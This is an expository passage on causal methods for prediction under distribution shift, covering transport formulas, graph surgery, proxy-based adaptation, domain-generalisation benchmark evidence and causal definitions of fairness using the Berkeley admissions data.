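The result concerns what follows from the graph alone. In the draft lottery, for example, the rules yield no formula for the effect of military service, so Angrist needed a further assumption, such as the absence of defiers. Linearity is another common assumption. Without such assumptions, researchers can sometimes still calculate upper and lower bounds on an effect.

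### Selection diagrams

Suppose a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and officials in New York, where people are older on average, want to know the treatment's effect there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, represent such problems with a selection diagram, which is a causal graph for both populations with extra square nodes labelled S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism producing that variable may differ between the populations, while variables without one have the same mechanism in both.

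In the trial example, S points to age, and age affects both treatment and outcome. An asterisk marks New York's distributions, and s* is the value of S that stands for New York. The effect there is

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The third line uses Rule 1. Once treatment is set, S is connected to the outcome only through age, so for people of known age, the city adds no information about the outcome. The last line uses Rule 3, because treatment does not change age. The result is a transport formula, which combines the trial's age-specific results with New York's age distribution.

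If the treatment raises recovery by 10 points in young people and 30 points in old people, then in a population that is 80% young, its average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points. In a population that is 30% young, the average effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points.

Demographers have averaged group-specific rates in this way for about a century and call it standardisation. Epidemiologists often get the same result by weighting the participants in a trial. Pearl and Bareinboim cite work by Cole and Stuart from 2010 on generalising an HIV trial to a target population. In the example, each young participant gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each old one a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and the weighted average effect is again 24 points. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If the trial had 1,000 participants, the 200 old ones would carry 70% of the weight, and the estimate would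 be about as precise as one from 390 participants with equal weights. If the trial had enrolled no old people, weighting could not make the sample represent them.

Reweighting trial results by the wrong variable can make the estimate for a new population less accurate than leaving them unweighted. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a case where age is unrecorded and language proficiency is used instead. Proficiency depends on age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. Suppose that 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, and that all the young have low proficiency and all the old have high proficiency. The trial there finds an effect of 10 points in the low-proficiency group and 30 points in the high-proficiency group. Suppose also that New York has the same age distribution, but people there learn the language earlier, so 70% have high proficiency. Reweighting by proficiency gives an estimate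 of 24 points for New York, but the true effect is still 14, as in Los Angeles.

The right formula therefore depends on where the difference between the populations arises:

| What Z is | What differs between the cities | Effect in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The age distribution | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) P*(z) |
| Language proficiency | How proficiency depends on age | P(y \| do(x)) |
| A biomarker between treatment and outcome | How the biomarker responds to treatment | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) P*(z \| x) |

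With the biomarker formula, researchers need only an observational study of treatment and biomarker in New York, provided that no hidden variable confounds the two. If the cities differ only in people's habit of taking the treatment, the trial's result needs no correction, because randomisation has already removed the influence of that habit.

Data on treatment, outcome and Z cannot show which row applies. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the age diagram can produce any distribution that the proficiency diagram can. The two diagrams still need different formulas.

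Do-calculus is also complete for transportability problems, and *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018) restates and builds on this result. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) automates the search for a derivation. The approach extends to combining several studies. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Pearl says that pooling them in a conventional meta-analysis amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". His alternative takes from each study only the relations it shares with the target population, and this can yield an answer that no single study could.

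### Predictors built by graph surgery

The same problem arises when a predictor is used in a new hospital. Invariant risk minimisation searches for stable relations by comparing data from several environments. A selection diagram can be used to find them before any data from a second environment are available, because the outcome's distribution conditional on a set of features is stable if those features d-separate the outcome from every S node.

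Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give an example in which a hospital wants to predict lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Prescribing policy varies between hospitals, so S points to aspirin:

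cancer → pain ← aspirin, with cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S.

Aspirin is a collider on the path from cancer to S. Conditioning on aspirin or its descendant, pain, opens that path, so no feature is safe to use. A method that can only drop features, an approach Subbaswamy and colleagues call graph pruning, therefore has to give every patient the average risk.

Their alternative, graph surgery, keeps the features but replaces the unstable mechanism. An ordinary model learns

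P(cancer | pain, aspirin) ∝ P(cancer) P(aspirin | cancer) P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

The middle factor depends on the prescribing policy. Graph surgery predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside, at the value the patient actually has. This deletes the factor:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Suppose that 10% of patients have lung cancer and that, among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have pain. At the training hospital, 60% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others take aspirin. For patients who have pain and take aspirin, the surgical predictor puts the probability of cancer at 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40% at every hospital. The table compares this predictor with the alternatives, assuming that the last hospital's policy swaps the two rates of aspirin use.

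| Who gets aspirin | Actual risk | Ordinary model | Surgery | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly smokers (training hospital) | 67% | 67% | 40% | 10% |
| Everyone at the same rate | 40% | 67% | 40% | 10% |
| Mostly non-smokers | 18% | 67% | 40% | 10% |

Surgery still uses aspirin as a predictor, since pain that persists despite a painkiller is a stronger sign of cancer. But it discards the information that patients on aspirin probably smoke, which was useful at the training hospital. In a simulation on this graph by Subbaswamy and colleagues, ordinary regression predicted best close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away, while the error of surgery stayed nearly flat. Surgery can also be used when the rate of cancer itself varies between hospitals, whereas pruning has no stable solution in that case. It then drops P(cancer) too and predicts from the remaining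 factor.

When the graph has hidden variables, the data may not determine the interventional distribution. The algorithm therefore tries every set of features to condition on, uses the completeness results to discard the distributions it cannot compute, and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns only stable predictors and fails only when no stable surgical predictor exists. Surgery can also solve every problem that pruning can.

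These proofs take the diagram as given. To test the method on real data, the researchers predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using 17,379 records. They drew a plausible diagram in which the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind differ by season, then trained on three seasons of a year and tested on the fourth. Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests, and anchor regression had the lowest, or tied for it, in the other five. Surgery beat ordinary regression in only four. The researchers note that surgery tended to win where ordinary regression did badly, and attribute this to surgery's stability. However, in the season where ordinary regression did worst, with a squared error of 47.7, surgery did worse, at 54.8. Nobody knows the true diagram for bicycle rentals, so the experiment cannot show whether poor results come from the method or from an incorrect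 diagram.

### When the shifting variable is hidden

Graph surgery removes a mechanism that varies. Sometimes a learner would do better to adapt to the variation, if it has unlabelled data from the new hospital. Most methods for this assume either covariate shift, where P(Y | X) stays the same, or label shift, where P(X | Y) does. Both assumptions fail if the hospitals differ in the mix of some unrecorded group U that affects features and outcome alike. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, assume instead that everything stays the same within each group and only the groups' shares change. Then

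P*(y | x) ∝ Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x) · P*(u)/P(u).

The ratio at the end is the weight from the reweighted trial. Suppose the groups are two levels of income, and a test is positive for 60% of low-income patients and 20% of the others. Among patients who test positive, 50% of the low-income ones and 10% of the others have the disease. If 20% of the training hospital's patients have low incomes, a positive test there means a 27% risk of disease. At a hospital where 70% of patients have low incomes, it means a 45% risk.

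If the training hospital had recorded income, the new hospital could work out its income mix from its test results alone. If 48% of its tests were positive, the only mix that would produce this rate is 70% low-income and 30% other. When neither hospital has recorded income, two kinds of auxiliary variable can be used instead. A proxy W is a noisy indicator of the group, such as the region where a patient lives. A concept C is a summary through which the features relate to the outcome, such as a doctor's note on the presence and spread of an infection. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use the way features, proxy and outcome vary together at each value of C to recover how the proxy depends on the group, and then the remaining distributions. Their method does not identify which group is which, but the sum over groups can be computed without those labels.

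The new hospital then has to supply only unlabelled features, and the model needs no retraining. But the conditions on the training data are strict:

- Within each group, the proxy is independent of everything else, and the features relate to the outcome only through the concept.
- The groups are discrete and no more numerous than the values of the features or of the proxy.
- Every group at the new hospital also occurs at the old one.
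- The groups differ enough in their features, proxies and outcomes for the equations to have a unique solution.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering the groups. They look for a bridge function h, whose average over the proxy reproduces the average outcome:

E[Y | c, x] = Σ_w h(w, c) P(w | c, x).

If the conditions below hold, the same h works in the new population, where the prediction is the average of h(w, c) over P*(w, c | x).

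A version with several training hospitals and no concepts shows why this works. All patients in this example have identical records. The disease affects 50% of those with low incomes and 10% of the others, and 80% of those with low incomes live in poor regions, compared with 20% of the others. At one hospital, 20% of patients have low incomes, so 32% come from poor regions and 18% have the disease. At another, half have low incomes, so 50% come from poor regions and 30% have the disease. A straight line through these two points, which can be drawn without knowing anyone's income, predicts a disease rate of 38% at a third hospital where 62% come from poor regions. This is correct, because 70% of patients there have low incomes, and 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. The values of the bridge function here are the line's heights at poor-region shares of 0% and 100%, which are −3% and 63% and do not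 need to be probabilities.

Tsai and colleagues do not need to know the number of groups, and with concepts the hidden variable can be continuous. But the new hospital has to record the proxy, and also the concepts unless there are several labelled training hospitals. The version with several hospitals needs at least as many hospitals as groups, and at least as many proxy values as groups. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of hospitals guarantees the right answer, although the method adapted well in experiments with two. Both versions need a completeness condition, unrelated to the completeness of do-calculus, which roughly means that any change in the hidden variable must show up in the observed data. For the version with several hospitals, Tsai and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" when to expect this.

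Proxies can fail in a similar way if two income groups live in the same regions, because region then cannot distinguish them. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) merges such groups into classes and shows that a predictor can still be determined if the mix of classes varies enough across the training populations. Its experiments, like the line through two hospitals, rely on synthetic or partly synthetic data. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) lists the general drawbacks of working around hidden variables, including extra measurements with their own errors and noisier estimates. Using a proxy also assumes that it means the same thing everywhere. If region matched income in 90% of cases at the third hospital, 66% of the patients would come from poor regions and the line would predict 41%.

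### Where the diagram comes from

All these methods begin with a diagram, and a wrong diagram gives a wrong answer with no warning. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that selection diagrams require more knowledge than ordinary causal graphs, because the analyst must also know where two populations differ. They argue that anyone who applies a result elsewhere makes such assumptions anyway, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A diagram makes the assumptions explicit so that others can criticize them.

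This defence works well for the aspirin example. If a cardiologist objected that hospitals also differ in how they record chest pain, the modeller would add an arrow from S to pain and find out at once whether a stable predictor remains. Invariant risk minimisation also depends on causal assumptions, but they are not visible in its objective function. For example, whether it should keep fever as a sign of influenza depends on which mechanisms vary.

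For images, the defence is much weaker. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) draw a diagram in which "core" factors produce the label, and core and "non-core" factors together produce the picture. Other papers they cite use different names for these factors, including content and style, semantic and variation factors, and causal and non-causal factors. They prove that a predictor that depends only on the core factors and has the lowest possible training error is also optimal in any new environment whose core factors all occurred in training. But nobody observes these factors, so do-calculus cannot produce a usable formula from them, and no one can check directly that a network depends on the core factors alone.

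Annotation partly solves this problem. Tsai and colleagues mention knee X-rays that come with clinical features of the joint, which can serve as concepts between the image and the severity of disease. Radiologists can debate whether those features omit anything relevant and add what is missing. Text and ordinary photographs seldom come with such a list, and researchers who disagree about whether an animal's posture is a core factor have no measurement to settle the question.

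## Do causal methods predict better on real data?

With labelled data from a new environment, we can measure how well a predictor works there even if we cannot check its causal assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, compared methods this way in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image data sets, including Colored MNIST and camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues. On each data set, every method used the same network and tried the same number of random settings. Neither IRM nor any other method reliably beat ERM.

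### Choosing a model without test data

Part of the problem is that researchers have to choose IRM's penalty weight λ, along with ordinary settings such as the learning rate. They usually hold out some examples from each training environment and choose the settings whose model predicts those examples best. On Colored MNIST, this method favours settings that produce models relying on colour.

Another rule chooses the settings by testing on a held-out training environment. This still favours models that rely on colour, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time in that environment. It also leaves only one environment for training, so IRM's penalty cannot be used to compare environments. A third rule chooses the settings using labelled data from the test environment, as in the original experiment.

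Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn as the test environment and averaged the results. When they chose settings by the first rule, ERM and IRM both scored about 52%. When they chose by the third, IRM scored about 68% and ERM about 58%. So IRM had good settings, but choosing by held-out training data did not find them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

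These results do not show whether the methods failed to find the causal features or those features would not have helped. The first explanation is plausible because IRM can fail in theory for several reasons. The two explanations are easier to distinguish with tabular data, because the columns have names and experts can sort them by hand into causal and non-causal features.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-sorted features

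Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the features of 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and used three categories:

- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue.
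- It is arguably causal if it belongs to the first category, or if it affects the outcome but may also be affected by it, or if an effect is plausible but uncertain.
- It is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

One task is to predict whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classify four as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal features are these four plus others on obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and the use of health services. Diabetes can change all of the added features, for example because patients improve their diets or gain weight on insulin. The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and health insurance,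 which the cost of treatment encourages people to buy. The other two features belong to none of these sets.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of standard models, including tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each method with 50 trials and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results are based on 42,000 trained models.

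Using all the features gave the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in new ones, although some of these wins are within the margin of error. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones in every task. Causal features also didn't make accuracy more stable. The drop in accuracy between training and new environments was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, because the model gave nearly everyone the majority label.

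Models restricted to causal features predicted little more than the majority label in seven of the 16 tasks. In the diabetes task, always predicting "no" comes within about a percentage point of the other models' accuracy. Accuracy doesn't distinguish models well when one answer is so common, but Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also hold for balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight. The models differ much more in the income task, where accuracies in new environments range from roughly 60% to 80%.

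Most surprisingly, in all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. The anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant predictor in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did very badly elsewhere.

The causal sets are poor approximations of the feature set the theory recommends. The guarantee for causal predictors assumes that the features include every direct cause of the outcome, but the diabetes set leaves out obesity because diabetes can also affect weight. For hospital deaths, the causal set has five of the 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict definition risks excluding real causes, so they also introduced the arguably causal set. But that set may also contain effects of the outcome, so neither set is the true list of causes.

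They therefore tested how much an error in sorting the features could matter. Removing any one feature from the causal set never made it predict better than the full set, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and again only ASSISTments had subsets that significantly beat the full set. All of those subsets lacked the feature recording which skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, so this exception doesn't support choosing features because they are causal.

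### IRM and causal discovery on the same tasks

IRM and REx need at least two training environments with enough data, which eight of the tasks provide. On those eight tasks, IRM, REx and three related methods never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the hand-picked causal sets in three tasks, and REx's was in four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features like the hand-picked ones, or may have predicted poorly.

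Algorithms that search for causes rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction, which often returns the empty set, returned causes in only one of the six tasks where it ran. The PC algorithm, which infers the arrows in a causal graph from tests of independence, returned causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, though this is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

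Nastl and Hardt consider their results consistent with the theory, but conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They argue that supporters of causal methods now have to provide real data sets where the methods succeed. They add that social scientists seldom expect an effect to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California.

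They offer a simple reason why using all the features might work. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best prediction for each combination is the same everywhere. This condition, called covariate shift, requires the features to account for the whole difference between environments. The argument fails if, for example, young graduates in one state earn less than those in another for reasons nobody recorded.

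### Hidden confounders and proxies

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute Nastl and Hardt's pattern to such unrecorded reasons. If a hidden variable U affects both features and outcome, then

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x),

which changes whenever the distribution of U does, even if every causal mechanism stays the same. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) starts from the same formula. A feature that neither affects the outcome nor results from it can then be useful as a proxy for U.

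The earlier example of income and disease shows how much such a proxy can help. The disease rate is 18% at the training hospital, where 20% of patients have low incomes, and 38% at the new hospital, where 70% do. If nobody records income and the model has no other features, it predicts 18% for everyone.

Now suppose that the records include region, which matches income in 80% of cases. At the training hospital, 30% of patients from poor regions have the disease, compared with 12% of other patients. Because more of the new hospital's patients come from poor regions, the same model's average prediction there rises to 23%. If region matched income in 95% of cases, the average would rise to 33%. Including region therefore removes between a quarter and three-quarters of the error in the average prediction, even though region has no effect on the disease.

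IRM would discard region because the risk within each region differs between hospitals. But the overall risk differs too, so even a representation that discards everything violates IRM's constraint, and no invariant predictor exists.

Unlabelled data from a new environment can sometimes replace a proxy. Suppose a hidden quantity U is 0, 10 and 20 at three hospitals, a measured feature X equals U plus individual variation, and Y = X − 2U. Within each hospital Y rises with X, but the hospitals' averages for X and Y are (0, 0), (10, −10) and (20, −20), so a regression on the pooled data can slope downwards. Adding the hospital's average of X as a second feature gives the correct rule, Y = X − 2 × average. Applying this rule at a fourth hospital requires only its patients' values of X. In a simulation of this type by Reddy and colleagues, linear regression on X alone, IRM and V-REx all learned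 the wrong direction. Supplying each environment's summary statistics corrected the direction but did not remove all the error.

They then trained five methods on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and Group DRO minimises error on the group where it is highest. The table shows average accuracy in new environments.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
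|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Reddy and colleagues repeated these figures in their slides for a 2026 conference. The website Paper Notes lists lower XGBoost accuracies for the published paper (64.4%, 72.8% and 72.9%), but the order is the same.

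Nearly all of XGBoost's improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones. Adding the remaining features improves its accuracy by only 0.3 points in one set of figures and 0.1 in the other, and slightly reduces the accuracy of three of the other methods. On these tasks, then, the main mistake was excluding likely causes whose status was uncertain. The evidence that features with no causal role improve predictions is much weaker. The low scores of IRM and V-REx also provide little evidence about invariance, because the table averages each method over five random settings without tuning.

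### Problems with the hidden-confounder argument

Reddy and colleagues also give a formal argument based on mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. They write φ for the features a model uses, E for the environment and Ŷ for the prediction, and state that if a hidden variable affects both features and outcome, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

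The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the information the prediction leaves unused. A learner should then, on this account, aim for accurate predictions within each environment, whether or not the relations are the same across environments. This conclusion remains in the abstract of the published version of *When Shift Happens*.

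The proof has a gap. For features that cause the outcome, it uses two inequalities:

I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) ≤ 0
I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) ≥ 0.

The two left sides are equal for any three variables, so both inequalities can hold only if this common value is exactly zero. The causal graph does not make it zero. For example, if one country has only pictures of cows on grass and another has equally many pictures, all of camels on sand, the background gives one bit of information about the animal in the pooled data but none within either country. The formula therefore gives zero when the correct answer is one.

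Their measurements of real data also have a problem. To show that hidden confounders shift between environments, they estimate several quantities, including I(Y; E | X), which measures how much the relation between features and outcome changes. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.8 and 2.2. These cannot be right, because the outcomes are yes-or-no labels and I(Y; E | X) therefore cannot exceed one bit.

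Even correct estimates would not identify the cause of the change. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, and these differences change who receives them even without a hidden confounder among households. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list possible confounders for several data sets. Its suggestions, such as state economic policy, are reasonable, but they are not evidence that those variables shifted. These objections do not rule out the idea of proxies, which does not depend on the formula, but it remains one plausible explanation among several.

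A companion paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), argues that tree ensembles such as XGBoost do comparatively well in these tasks because of boosting, which adds models one at a time to correct earlier errors. It argues that boosting implicitly sorts the data into environments that remain stable when hidden confounders shift, and then predicts well within each one.

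### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Another reply is that the tests were too easy. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If spurious correlations seriously reduced accuracy in new environments, the models that exploited them best should do well in training environments and badly there.

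A small example shows how large a shift has to be before that happens. An animal's shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, as does the background in the training data, and both features have independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best rule for the training data adds the two features. The next table compares it with a rule that uses only shape, as the background's average for cows changes and its average for camels changes in the opposite direction.

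| Background's average for cows | Shape plus background | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 84% |

Dropping the background improves prediction only after the background has lost more than half of its strength. The two rules predict equally well when its average strength is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In a benchmark where the average falls to 0.5, the spurious correlation weakens, but ERM still predicts better. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features predicted best only after a strong shift.

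*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading data sets audited in the paper still display it, which suggests that they cannot be used to test robustness to spurious correlations. The paper lists the few that can, and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

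Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. A data set without a reversal can't test whether a method can ignore a cue that reverses. But Nastl and Hardt wanted to know how well models perform when they move between real states, hospitals or groups of people. For that purpose, the absence of reversals is a finding, and keeping only the data sets where ERM fails would exaggerate the value of the alternatives. The audit limits what people can conclude from ERM's better results, but it does not show that harmful reversals are common.

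### Searching for the images where better models do worse

Average accuracy over a test set can hide subsets of examples on which models that were more accurate in the training environments do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025). Their method, OODSelect, takes many trained models and a record of which test examples each one gets right, then uses gradients to search for a subset on which accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy in the training environments. It found subsets with a negative correlation in widely used benchmarks, and some of them contained more than half of the test set.

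A search of this kind can produce the effect even when it isn't real. Suppose that two models are right on 80% and 70% of test images and that their errors are independent. Both models are right on 56% of the images, only the better one on 24%, and only the worse one on 14%. Removing the images that only the better model gets right leaves 76% of the test set. On this subset, the better model scores 56/76, or 74%, and the worse one 70/76, or 92%. The selection alone causes this reversal, so the size of a subset is not evidence that the effect is real.

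Using many models makes this harder, because chance errors average out. The most direct safeguard is to use one group of models to select the images and a different group to measure the correlation. In the example, two new models with the same accuracies and independent errors would score 80% and 70% on the selected images, and the reversal would disappear.

A reversal that persists in new models is real, but it could come from mislabelled images rather than a spurious correlation. If a picture of a cow is labelled "camel", the models that are best at recognising cows are the most likely to be marked wrong. A subset of mislabelled pictures would therefore show a negative correlation for any collection of competent models. Ruling this out requires looking at the selected images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent, which fits a shared cue better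 than scattered labelling errors, although labelling errors can also cluster.

Even if the subset is genuine, users cannot tell from it which model to choose. The model with the best average performance is still the better choice for a hospital whose patients resemble the whole test set, but it may be the worst for one whose patients resemble the subset. OODSelect needs labels to find the subset, so a new hospital cannot use it in advance to learn which of the two its patients resemble.

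### Learning when to use an unstable feature

A learner could decide separately for each environment whether to use a feature, rather than keeping or discarding it in all of them. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) takes this approach by learning when to use spurious correlations. Anchor regression also compromises between the two extremes, but its user sets the compromise before seeing the new environment.

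Colored MNIST shows what a learner can find out without labels. The digit matches the final label 75% of the time everywhere. If the colour matches it with probability q, then colour and digit agree with each other in a fraction

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

of pictures. This is 65% and 70% in the training environments and 30% in the test environment. Nobody needs labels to count these agreements. Someone who sees 30% can solve for q = 0.1 and use the colour in reverse, which is right 90% of the time. The best invariant rule is right only 75% of the time, so the unstable feature is the more valuable one once the learner knows how it has changed.

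However, the calculation assumes that the digit is the stable feature. If colour had instead stayed right 85% of the time and the digit had changed, an agreement rate of 30% would mean that the digit now matches the label only 21% of the time. Reversing the colour would then give the wrong label 85% of the time. Unlabelled data can show that something has changed, but identifying what changed requires an assumption or some labels.

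Reddy and colleagues describe a method by Eastwood and colleagues that uses unlabelled test data to adjust unstable features. The method requires the unstable features to be independent of the stable ones given the label, as colour and digit are here. On a real medical data set, ERM remained competitive with this method.

*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) estimates a hidden environment for each example and sends the example to classifiers, or "experts", specialised for different environments. Its tests include PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. With three experts, average accuracy was 84.1% when the numerical description of the environment had 10 dimensions and 80.4% when it had 15. On cartoons, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 69.2%. A user without labelled cartoons cannot tell which setting to choose, which is the difficulty that DomainBed exposed.

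*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) considers environments that affect the outcome directly, so even the relation between the outcome and all its true causes can vary from one environment to another. It assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution of environments, and it seeks good average performance on new ones. This is a reasonable goal for a company installing a model in hundreds of ordinary hospitals, but it offers less protection to a hospital unlike the others.

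### Which shifts favour which features

The case for using all the features is strongest when environments differ mainly in the mix of people, or when a spurious relation weakens but keeps its direction. Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks appear to be mostly of this kind. The case also holds when a hidden confounder shifts and the extra features track it, as long as they track it the same way in the new environment. Discarding unstable features is better when their relation to the outcome may disappear or reverse, as when a hospital changes who gets aspirin. In the cow-and-camel table, the stable rule does 34 points better than the rule that uses the background under a full reversal, and 8 points worse if nothing changes. Dropping the background is therefore the better choice if those two cases are equally likely, but not if a full reversal has less than about a one-in-five chance.

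Some of the most dangerous shifts come from using the model. Nastl and Hardt suggest pneumonia as a case where causal methods may help, citing 2015 work by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. In that work's hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. If doctors used it to decide whom to treat at home, they would withhold the care that had kept those patients alive.

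Sorting features into causes and non-causes would not prevent this error, since asthma does affect a pneumonia patient's risk. The doctors need P(death | patient, do(treat at home)), but the records show what happened under a different policy. A benchmark using more records from hospitals with that same policy would give the dangerous model a good score, because its predictions are correct as long as nobody uses them to change how patients are treated.

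## Causal definitions of fairness

Fairness has no measure comparable to accuracy at a new hospital, which can be used to test a model's robustness. A gap between two groups can have several causes, and people object to some more than others.

### The Berkeley admissions data

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. But departments made their own admissions decisions, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments that leave a different impression.

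| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. Departments A and B, which accepted most of their applicants, received 51% of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's. Weighting each department by its total number of applicants gives an average admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page.

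The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the two hospitals and the new drug, but the graph is different because department is a mediator, whereas the hospital was a confounder. An applicant's sex can affect the choice of department, but not the other way around. Adjusting for department therefore removes one of the routes by which sex affects admission. We cannot tell from the table whether that route counts as discrimination.

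### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a college has two departments. The first admits 60% of men and 55% of women, and the second admits 20% of men and 15% of women. Of the men, 70% apply to the first department, compared with 30% of the women. The overall rates are

men: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%
women: 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 15% = 27%.

The 21-point gap combines a direct and an indirect effect of sex. If women kept their choice of department but were admitted at the men's rates, their overall rate would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. This rise of 5 points is the direct effect. If they instead kept their own admission rates but chose departments as men do, their overall rate would be 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 15% = 43%. This rise of 16 points is the indirect effect.

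In general, let Y(x, W(x′)) be the outcome a person would have with sex x if the mediator W took the value it would have had under sex x′. Writing 0 for women and 1 for men,

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]
natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, W(1))] − E[Y(0, W(0))].

The effects are called "natural" because each person's mediator takes the value it would have had under one sex or the other, rather than a single value that an experimenter sets for everyone. James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the idea in epidemiology in 1992, and Pearl gave it a general definition in 2001.

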